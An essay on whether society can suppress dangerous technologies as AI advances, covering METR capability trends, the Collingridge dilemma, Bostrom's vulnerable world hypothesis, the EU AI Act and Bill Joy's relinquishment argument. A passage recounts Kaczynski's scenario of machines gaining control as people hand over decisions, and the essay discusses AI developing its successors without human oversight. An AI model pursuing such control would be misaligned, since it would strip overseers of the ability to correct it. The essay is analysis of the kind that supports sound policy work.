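# Should society permit "good" technologies and suppress "evil" ones as machine superintelligence approaches?

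## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Selective restraint is the practice of deliberately stopping or slowing some technologies while letting others continue. Governments, scientists and companies have tried it on atomic energy, genetic engineering and industrial chemicals, and in 2026 it became a political issue again because of artificial intelligence (AI). The worry is that technology grows exponentially and may eventually produce machines far more capable than people. A society that allowed every technology to develop would then get dangerous ones along with useful ones, possibly faster than it could respond. Should society choose which technologies to allow, and can it?

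Whether society should suppress a technology depends partly on whether it can. A ban that seems wise may do harm if only careful developers obey it. Even a ban that everyone obeys may be a mistake, because people may go without medicines or energy they would otherwise have had, and hardly anyone notices such losses. But society cannot recover from some harms, and if it waits for proof of them, it will act too late. Legislatures and laboratories have already decided which technologies to allow, although philosophers still disagree about whether a technology can be good or evil in itself.

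### The main terms

Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. This wording is close to that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term common. A program that beats every human only at chess, or even only at mathematics, does not qualify. Nobody is known to have built a superintelligence. Legal definitions differ from this one and from each other.

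Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work that produces more capable AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks would design even better machines, and so on. People now use the term loosely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, separates "weak" from "strong" recursion and criticizes the public debate for conflating different things. The essay supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight, but it treats using AI to improve AI as a long-standing practice.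 A rule against recursive self-improvement in the broad sense would cover a programmer using a coding assistant, while a rule in the narrow sense would not affect most current practice.

A technology is dual-use if the same materials, knowledge or machine can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The standard example is the Haber process for making ammonia, which gave farmers cheap fertiliser and armies explosives. Dual use is the main practical obstacle to sorting technologies into good and evil, since stopping the harmful use may also stop the beneficial one.

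A moratorium is a halt that, unlike a permanent ban, is meant to end when stated conditions are met. In the 2010s, while experts assessed the risk, the United States imposed one on funding for experiments that could make lethal influenza viruses spread more easily among mammals. The distinction matters when reading the bills to halt superintelligence that American legislators proposed in 2026.

### Why exponential growth strains control

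A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. Exponential growth can be slow. For example, savings at 2 per cent interest take about 35 years to double. A society struggles to keep up when the doubling time is short compared with the time it needs to make decisions.

A quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every D months reaches N₀ × 2^(t/D) after t months. If it doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in a year (2³) and 64-fold in two years (2⁶). If a law took two years from first hearing to final vote, the quantity at the vote would be 64 times what experts described at the first hearing, and half of that final amount would have been added in the last four months.

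Legislators might try to allow for this by setting the legal limit well above the present level. But a limit of ten times today's level would last only D × log₂10 months, or about 13 months if the doubling time is four months. Raising the limit to a hundred times today's level would add only another 13 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years | Time until a limit set 10 times higher is reached |
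|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 13 months |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 23 months |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 40 months |
| 5 years | 1.15-fold | 1.3-fold | 16.6 years |

The four-month figure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the length of task that leading models can complete has doubled in four months. METR times people on a large set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time (METR also reports a stricter 80 per cent version). An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model works for eight hours, or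 that it is twice as intelligent as one with a four-hour horizon.

The estimated doubling time has changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, contrasts METR's older figure of seven months with a newer pace of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post also predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizeable share of all spending on computation and can no longer grow faster than the rest.

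Measurement is weakest for the newest models. After METR (2026) enlarged its test set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. In a note that March, METR (2026) acknowledged that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models ran out of tasks they could fail, and that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, includes only public models, some of them added well after release. A company's unreleased models may have time horizons twice as long as any shown there.

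ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter by rerunning the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, a shift of that size changes the date at which models reach any given level by under five months, which makes it less alarming for a legislature. A 10 per cent change in the doubling time still matters, because over two years horizons would grow 44-fold if they doubled every 4.4 months and about 100-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months.

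A more damaging objection is that the tasks are the wrong ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that automatically marked tests favour tidy problems, and that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show far shorter task lengths on real work. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's curve would predict if extended. Four months at one company is a short series, and Naam notes that he had little comparable data from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Still, he disputes the slope, and all the arithmetic above depends on it. The 64-fold figure is best taken as an illustration of what a four-month doubling would do to a two-year process, not as a forecast of how capable AI will be in two years.

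### Where AI stood in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as measured by the company's own index of test scores. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, mainly as an assistant to human staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3 times and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. It also reports that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most useful, which means outsiders have to take much of the result on trust.

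Two weeks later, on 20 November, METR released an update to its own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure. The models did badly on the new tests that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, when they were asked to design new evaluations of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. The models are some way from superintelligence, and they are weak in a skill that full recursive self-improvement would need.

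If AI starts to speed up its own development, the doubling time will shorten. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, two years bring roughly 400-fold growth, compared with 64-fold at a constant doubling time. The doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + …) never total more than 40 months, however many are added. No real process can double infinitely often in 40 months, so the pattern would have to break before then, but the example shows how sharply a small acceleration compounds. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent longer than the last, because the easy discoveries have already been made, two years bring about 30-fold growth. Much of the disagreement over how urgent restraint is concerns which of these two patterns is closer to the truth.

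### The Collingridge dilemma

Speed would matter less if people could see early which technologies to stop. David Collingridge, a British scholar at the University of Aston, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they usually cannot, a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is still easy to change, little is known about its effects, so nobody has enough evidence of harm to justify control. By the time the evidence is in, firms, workers and customers have adapted to the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

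A rough formula relates Collingridge's dilemma to how fast a technology spreads. Let K be the scale of use at which the technology's harms become plain, C the scale at which too many people depend on it for change to be practical, and D the time its use takes to double. The period in which society both knows enough and can still act is D × log₂(C/K). If C is eight times K, that period lasts 15 years when use doubles every five years, and one year when use doubles every four months. If C is smaller than K, there is no such period, which is the dilemma in its strict form. The formula is not Collingridge's, and real technologies do not have such sharp thresholds. The spread of AI also differs from METR's task length, which could grow 64-fold while use grew far less.

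Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma rather than concluding that control is hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that most people who cite the dilemma ignore these remedies. He advised keeping several options open, preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, and being wary of projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He also saw competition as an obstacle, since rivals racing along one path stop looking at others. AI does well on some of these tests and badly on others. Developers can alter or withdraw a model they run themselves within hours, but training one takes expensive, specialised computing sites, and the competition is intense.

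Societies have controlled technology better than the strict form of the dilemma would allow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article from the 2010s, points out that industrial countries have brought many risks under control since Collingridge wrote. Even when a new factory uses a new process, regulators know what to look for in its smoke because the chemistry is familiar. According to the article, nuclear power, which Collingridge took as his clearest case, has a remarkably good safety record because the dangers are concentrated in a small number of plants with competent operators and layers of backup. The article is less optimistic about "weakly defined technologies", where one name covers many different activities and any legal boundary is likely to include too much or too little. It lists artificial intelligence as an example.

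### The means of suppression

A society that decides to stop or slow a technology has six main instruments, and they differ in whom they reach.

- Funders can refuse money. This is quick and works well on university research. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that a public agency's refusal also sways privately funded scientists, but a company with its own revenue can ignore it.
- Professional norms work through reputation: researchers agree not to do certain experiments, and shun those who do. They need a community small enough for people to know one another.
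- Licensing forbids an activity without a permit and sends inspectors to check. It suits reactors and airlines better than anything one can do in a spare room.
- Export control lets a technology live at home and keeps it from foreigners. American civilians can buy night-vision equipment freely, but its makers need a licence to sell it abroad.
- Criminal law punishes the forbidden act, and so depends on an exact definition of the act and some way of detecting it.
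- A treaty extends any of these across borders, though only to the states that join and only as far as they can verify one another's conduct.

The fastest instruments on this list have the shortest reach. A funding agency can act within weeks, but a treaty with inspections takes years, and a four-month doubling time means an eightfold increase in each of those years.

### Four questions for every case

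Past attempts at selective restraint are the best evidence on whether a new one could work, and the same four questions apply to each.

1. What was sorted, and by what criterion? People have drawn lines around materials, experiments, products and uses, and a line around a material is much easier to police than one around an intention.
2. Who decided? It may have been scientists, officials, legislators or firms. Genus and Stirling fault Collingridge himself for never explaining how to determine which people a technology affects, or how to give them real influence over the decision.
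3. Did the line hold? Some lines fail through open defiance. Others fail because research moves around them, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts of clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell work.
4. Did the judgment prove right? This is the hardest to answer. If people went ahead and no disaster followed, they may have judged the risk well or they may have been lucky. If they held back and no disaster followed, the restraint may have prevented one, or there may never have been anything to prevent.

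## Whether a technology can itself be good or evil

A plan to permit good technologies and suppress evil ones assumes that a technology can be good or evil. Many engineers and a few philosophers deny this. Their view, called the value-neutrality thesis, is that technologies have no moral value in themselves and only their uses do. The same knife can peel an orange for a starving person or kill an innocent one. If the thesis is true, the law should restrain people who misuse technology and leave inventors alone. John Danaher, writing for the IEET (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), observes that the thesis comforts inventors because it seems to absolve them of whatever others do with their creations.

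### The case for neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the fullest defence of the view that technology is value-neutral in a 2014 paper whose title begins "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Miller reconstructs and answers his argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. In this reconstruction, Pitt argues that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could find those values by examining the artefacts. Since he thinks they cannot, he concludes that either artefacts contain no values or the claim that they do is trivial.

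Pitt supports the second step by asking where the racism is in the blueprint of a road bridge said to express its designer's racism. Someone might point to the figure for the clearance, but that is a distance, and the drawing is full of distances, such as the depth of the roadbed, that nobody calls racist. He also gives the example of a university football stadium. The president sees prestige in it, the players see a route to a professional career, and the students see everything they like about the place. Pitt asks whose values the stadium contains, if it contains any. He prefers to say that values belong to people. He defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of a kind that motivates action, and a bridge or a stadium can't endorse anything.

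Heyndels (2023) objects to that definition in *Technology and Neutrality*, arguing that a value such as fairness is something people can endorse, not the act of endorsing it. Defining values as endorsements would by itself rule out any object containing one, so there would be no point in looking for them in blueprints.

Heyndels also replies that the blueprint challenge works only because Pitt describes the bridge in the language of physics, as lengths, weights and colours. Nobody could recognise a hammer from such a description either. A hammer is something people make to drive nails, and an investigator learns this by studying its makers and users, much as a biologist works out what an organ is for. If investigators can discover functions, and some functions, such as a gas chamber's, are morally loaded, then they can discover values too.

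Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a single possible counterexample refutes him. The gas chamber is one, and the sea dike, which Miller takes from the philosophers van de Poel and Kroes, is another. The dike's function (keeping the water out) is hard to tell apart from the value it serves (safety from floods). These examples show only that some artefacts carry values. A society that wants to sort its technologies needs to know which ones do and what values they carry, and most of the technologies people argue about resemble the knife more than the gas chamber.

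### Designers, effects and probable users

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" that technologies can be political in two ways. First, a particular design can settle a political dispute. Winner claimed that Robert Moses, the planner who shaped much of twentieth-century New York, deliberately made the overpasses on the Long Island parkways too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Second, some kinds of technology require, or at least favour, a certain political order whoever designs them. An atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command, for example, while solar panels are merely more compatible with local control than large power stations are.

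Sociologists have since disputed the bridge story. Bernward Joerges argued in 1999 that parkway rules already kept buses off, and the same year Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper pointed to evidence that buses did reach the beach. Miller takes no side and treats the story as true for the sake of argument. Heyndels thinks the history hardly matters, because an imaginary bridge would refute a claim that something is impossible just as well as a real one. The logic is sound, but it does not help a regulator. If the rules already kept buses off the parkways, the low bridges changed little about who reached the beach, whatever Moses intended. Restraint is meant to change a technology's effects, and a designer's bad motives are poor evidence of what those effects are.

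Miller proposes a test that relies less on biography. An artefact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to do so effectively, and has those features for no other good reason. Miller's examples of values that mostly go unnoticed include city benches with high bars between the seats to stop homeless people from lying down. The benches also show how easily a designer can escape the test, since a council can say that the bars help elderly people stand up.

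On the remaining view, a technology's value depends on the effects it makes likely among its probable users. Melvin Kranzberg, a historian of technology, anticipated this view in 1985 in what he called his first law: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant that the same technology has different results in different settings, and he cited the insecticide DDT, which rich countries banned for its damage to wildlife while India went on using it against malaria. Klenk makes the idea more exact in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, which bases an artefact's values on its affordances, meaning the actions it makes more likely in given circumstances, rather than on its designers' intentions. If values came from intentions, outsiders would struggle to know what they were, and they could never change after the design was finished.

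Some philosophers argue that a gun turns whoever holds it into a potential gunman. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that he knew he would sooner or later pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Miller uses the contrast to question arguments from personal experience, but one would expect such different experiences if a gun's effect depends on who is holding it and where.

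On this view, the value of a technology in a given world is roughly the difference between how things would probably go there with it and without it. Labeling a technology "good" or "evil" therefore requires specifying the world as well as the technology, and a list of technologies leaves out the world.

### A handgun, a vaccine and a nuclear power station

The handgun is Pitt's central example. The same pistol may serve a police officer, a robber or a target shooter, and whoever fires it remains responsible. Reid, in *A philosophy of gun violence*, argues that guns are inherently non-neutral because their design predisposes people to one intentional use. Miller's test supports Reid up to a point, since a pistol has many features that make sense only for firing bullets accurately. But the test only identifies lethal force as the pistol's function. Data on probable users are better evidence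 of whether that function is good to have in the house. Studdert and colleagues (2020), in *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California*, followed 26 million adults for up to 12 years. Men who owned handguns died by suicide at more than three times the rate of men who did not, and women who owned them at about seven times the rate of other women. Some of these people may have bought a gun because they already meant to use it on themselves, though about half of the owners' gun suicides came more than a year after they first acquired one. A pistol kept at home is therefore not neutral for a person in a crisis, but these findings are little guide to the value of a pistol in a police armoury.

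A vaccine resembles the sea dike in that its function, protecting people from disease, is also the reason to value it. Pitt could reply that people also misuse vaccines. In 2011 the CIA used a sham hepatitis B vaccination drive as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, and militants there later cited it as a reason to attack polio workers. This case fits Pitt's view, because the harm came entirely from how vaccination was used.

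A technology can go from doing more good than harm to the reverse even if it stays the same and nobody misuses it. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which in rare cases regains its strength, spreads and paralyses people. While wild polio was common, the vaccine prevented vastly more paralysis than it caused. The wild type 2 virus disappeared after 1999, and from then on the type 2 part of the vaccine carried a risk with almost no benefit. Health authorities withdrew that part worldwide in April 2016. Vaccine-derived strains were still circulating, immunity fell, and outbreaks paralysed more than 3,000 children over the following years. The authorities had good reason to stop considering the type 2 part beneficial, but withdrawing it when they did still turned out badly.

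Nuclear power stations are the best test of Winner's second claim. A station needs guards, specialist staff and an authority to look after its waste for a very long time. It does not seem to need an authoritarian state, since reactors have run for decades in France and Sweden as well as in the Soviet Union. The weaker claim, that reactors favour large central institutions, still holds. As for effects, a station that replaces a coal plant saves people from breathing coal smoke, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits the industry with a very good safety record. But the same kind of station poses different risks in a war zone, as Ukraine discovered when Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022.

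### The urn of inventions

Even if the value of a technology depends on the world it enters, there may be technologies that no world like ours could survive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

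His main thought experiment starts from real history. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", went for a walk in annoyance, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both hard to make. He then imagines that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

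In this "easy nukes" world, Szilard has no good way to keep the secret. He cannot persuade many colleagues to stay silent without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If he gets the American government to ban nuclear physics, the expelled students and professors will wonder why, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will discover it anyway. After the first few cities are destroyed, governments will have the political will to confiscate glass, batteries and magnets, but broken glass lies everywhere and some people will have hidden supplies. In the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids.

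Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity. The semi-anarchic default condition is the present state of the world, in which states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing even the gravest crimes, and no mechanism reliably solves global problems where countries' vital security is at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, including self-interest, and a few, whom he calls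 the "apocalyptic residual", are willing to destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves.

A world can be vulnerable in four ways:

- **Type 1 ("easy nukes").** Destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about. The easier the act, the less harm each one needs to do.
- **Type 2a ("safe first strike").** A few powerful actors can devastate the world and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, so that whichever side fired first would survive. A race to build superintelligence could fall under this heading: the leader might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a less careful rival.
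- **Type 2b ("worse global warming").** Great numbers of people each gain a little from an act that does a little damage, and the damage adds up.
- **Type 0 ("surprising strangelets").** A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning, well-coordinated people devastate the world by accident, for example with a physics experiment that converts ordinary matter into another form. Such an experiment is extremely unlikely to go wrong, but experts do miscalculate. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons and got 15.

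Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that many people believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, poison or hacking, but says he has never seen a data series that shows this for any of them. He also repeats the lawyers' warning that extreme cases make bad law. The lack of data counts against a claimed trend but not against a sudden discovery, since no statistics on explosives collected before 1938 would have predicted the atomic bomb. But if past data can hardly count against the hypothesis, they also cannot show how much freedom or money it is worth giving up to guard against the danger.

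### A black ball is black relative to a world

The urn is slightly misleading because it makes the colour look like a property of the ball. Bostrom's definition refers to devastation unless the world leaves its default condition, so the danger depends partly on the state of the world. He also allows that a vulnerability can close, for instance when somebody invents a cheap defence.

A rough calculation shows how much a technology's danger depends on how many people can obtain it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no threat of punishment would deter. In a population of 8 billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If easy nukes existed and a tenth of those 8,000 each destroyed one city, 800 cities would be destroyed. If the same bomb required equipment that only 100,000 people could obtain, the expected number of such people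 among them, at the same rate, would be 0.1. The bomb would be just as powerful, but it would be a serious security problem rather than the end of civilisation.

Better policing would change the shade of most balls in this way, but not of a Type 0 ball, because police cannot prevent an accident when everybody involved believes the activity is safe. Even here the danger depends on the state of the world, specifically on what physicists know before they switch the machine on.

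A permanent list of evil technologies would go out of date, because a dangerous technology may become tolerable once a defence exists, and others may become dangerous as equipment gets cheaper.

### Four responses

Of the four ways Bostrom considers to make a vulnerable world safe, limiting technological development is the closest to selective restraint. Stopping all development is hardly realistic, and he thinks the permanent stagnation that would follow would itself be an existential catastrophe. Avoiding a few dangerous directions makes more sense. His example is laser isotope separation, a way to enrich uranium that could make it possible to produce bomb material with less energy and in a smaller plant. A slight saving on nuclear electricity would not justify that risk. He also favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which he calls differential technological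 development, but he doubts that delay alone can deal with a lasting vulnerability.

The next option, changing people's motives, would reduce the risk only modestly. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many willing destroyers a future technology would require. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, within a range of k orders of magnitude, with today's residual at the top. Halving the residual lowers it by log₁₀2, or about 0.30, orders of magnitude and so removes 0.30/k of the risk. That is 10 per cent if k is three and 5 per cent if k is six. Greater altruism would also do little about Type 2b risk. Bostrom guesses that a gain of under 1 per cent of income would tempt half the world into a damaging act. If people became twice as hard to tempt, disaster would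 be averted only where the gain was between 1 and 2 per cent.

That leaves extremely effective preventive policing, for threats from individuals, and strong global governance, for threats from states. As an example of what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI software monitors the feed and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. It would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to react, so he suggests that governments could develop the capability beforehand and hold most of it in reserve.

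Bostrom raises the objection that such a surveillance system could itself be a catastrophe. He writes of "turnkey totalitarianism" and warns that if a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He does not judge whether the surveillance would be worth it overall. He partly answers the objection by suggesting that designers could require several independent bodies to consent before anyone used the system, and that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic.

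Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, adds in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He argues that surveillance drifts towards totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so enlarges the apocalyptic residual. A novel is weak evidence for this. On Bostrom's assumptions the harm would also be limited, because doubling the residual would raise Type 1 risk by no more than about a tenth of its former level. Effective surveillance could reduce the risk by far more than that.

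The danger of permanent tyranny is harder to answer. Let p be the probability that a black ball appears that surveillance would stop but nothing milder would, and q the added probability that surveillance hardens into a tyranny nobody can remove. Let D and T be how bad devastation and tyranny are. If we ignore lesser effects such as reduced crime and lost privacy, the system is worth building only if pD is greater than qT. Devastation in Bostrom's sense leaves up to 85 per cent of people alive and able to rebuild, whereas a permanent tyranny by definition allows no recovery. If T is ten times D, a 1 per cent added chance of tyranny cancels out the benefit of a 10 per cent chance of stopping a black ball. Nobody has a reliable estimate of p or q.

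Ćirković would rather map the possible technologies, and how each depends on others, before drawing more balls from the urn. Society could then see roughly where the black balls lie and avoid them, much as a good mechanic knows which parts of a car tend to fail without monitoring every part. This is compatible with Bostrom's metaphor, since he allows that a ball's texture may hint at its colour. But mechanics have seen the same failures before, while the effects of unbuilt technologies are hard to predict, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma. Publishing an accurate map would also bring back Szilard's problem, because if there are easy ways to destroy a city, the map would show people how.

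### What a label can attach to

People who call a technology "evil" and say it should be stopped may be referring to an object or material, a use, a line of research, or a level of capability.

| The label attaches to | Example | What an inspector looks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object or material | Highly enriched uranium | The material itself | Fails when the ingredients are ordinary, as in "easy nukes" |
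| A use | Live facial recognition by police in the street | What somebody does with a lawful tool | People can hide their purpose or change it |
| A line of research | Laser isotope separation | Grants, papers and laboratories | A ban hints at what there is to find |
| A level of capability | Superintelligence | Results on tests | Needs a good test, preferably before anyone reaches the level |

The same worry can usually justify labeling any of several things evil. To stop terrorists from getting atomic bombs, a government can guard uranium, outlaw bomb-making, or discourage research into cheaper enrichment. Guarding uranium is the easiest of these to enforce, but an AI model can't be guarded in the same way because it is a file of numbers that anyone who obtains it can copy. The computer chips used to train the model are easier to find, but they are also used for a great deal of harmless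 work.

Labeling a capability good or evil comes closest to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns what people become able to do, not which device they use. Such a label also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. But it depends heavily on measurement, and METR's trouble finding tasks that the newest models fail shows how quickly a test can become too easy.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

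Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and the original list of bans has applied since 2 February 2025. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that manipulates people or exploits their age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm. The article also bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, and predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Developers may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use it to deduce race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data. The police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as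 finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

An amending law known as the Omnibus lengthened the list. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026.

Most of these prohibitions cover particular uses of a technology, not the technology itself. Software that recognises faces may still unlock a phone, and software that reads emotions may still help a doctor. This is close to what Pitt would recommend. It works reasonably well for a product with one main purpose, such as a mood monitor sold to call centres, because the regulator can tell from how the product is sold what it is for.

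A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The same model can draft a letter, write software and describe the expression on a face in a photograph. If a manager uploads a picture from a staff meeting and asks who looks resentful, that use may be illegal, even though the developer didn't sell an emotion detector and may not know that the person in the picture is an employee. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects developers to build in safeguards against misuse they can reasonably foresee. That is sensible, but it applies the label "good" or "evil" to what the model will or can do rather than to what a customer does with it.

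The Act's history shows the same shift. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and the final law gained a chapter on such models. Its heaviest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The American bills to ban superintelligence also define what they forbid by level of capability.

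## Bill Joy's call to give up three technologies

Bill Joy made the best-known modern case for giving up certain technologies. He was a computing insider who had co-founded Sun Microsystems, served as its chief scientist, and worked on the Unix operating system and the Java programming language. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules) could wipe out humanity, and that people should stop developing the parts that are too dangerous. He called this relinquishment, and meant it to cover the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge as well as the making of machines.

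Joy's worry began in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book about people merging with intelligent machines. The passage that troubled him most turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. In Kaczynski's scenario, machines gain control without rebelling. People hand over one decision after another because the machines make better decisions, until society is too complicated to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions were criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning.

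### Why these three technologies

A machine or organism that copies itself can turn one mistake into billions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy took his extreme case from the engineer Eric Drexler, who had warned that artificial "bacteria" tough enough to outcompete real ones could reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. That speed is arithmetically possible. A replicator with the mass of a bacterium, about 10⁻¹⁵ kg, needs about 100 doublings to reach 10¹⁵ kg, roughly the dry mass of everything alive. At one doubling an hour, that takes just over four days. Real bacteria can double in 20 minutes but have never come close to doing this, because they run out of food or something eats them. So Joy's extreme case requires much more than self-copying, because the replicator would also have to escape the limits on every existing organism.

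Joy also thought that these technologies would be easy to misuse. Building an atomic bomb required plutonium or enriched uranium and closely guarded information. But Joy expected that someone designing plagues or tiny machines would need neither rare materials nor a large plant, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Bostrom made the same point 19 years later with his "easy nukes" thought experiment.

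Joy argued that incentives make the problem worse. Governments developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and there is no profit in publicising the dangers. Each step towards these technologies, such as a better crop or a cure, is also sensible on its own, so there is no obvious moment to refuse. Joy learned how hard refusing can be from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists started work because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb, but they carried on after Germany had surrendered.

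Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Fleeing into space would leave most people behind, and the survivors might take the danger with them. Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of tiny machines that would work like an immune system for the planet, but Joy feared that it might attack the life it was meant to protect. He then extended the objection, in a couple of sentences, to shields against engineered diseases and robots. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a vaccine is a shield against a disease and is usually less dangerous than the disease.

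### What Joy wanted to stop, and how he would check

Joy never listed the experiments or products he would forbid. He accepted that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care, and he described his main fear about genetic engineering as narrow, that someone would release an engineered plague, deliberately or by accident. But he also wrote that some knowledge is best forgone, and he named whole fields throughout. Most of his critics thought he wanted to give up those fields entirely.

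Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without waiting for other countries. Joy explained that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a rich country that invents them does the hard part for its enemies. Countries later made this restraint treaty law through the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

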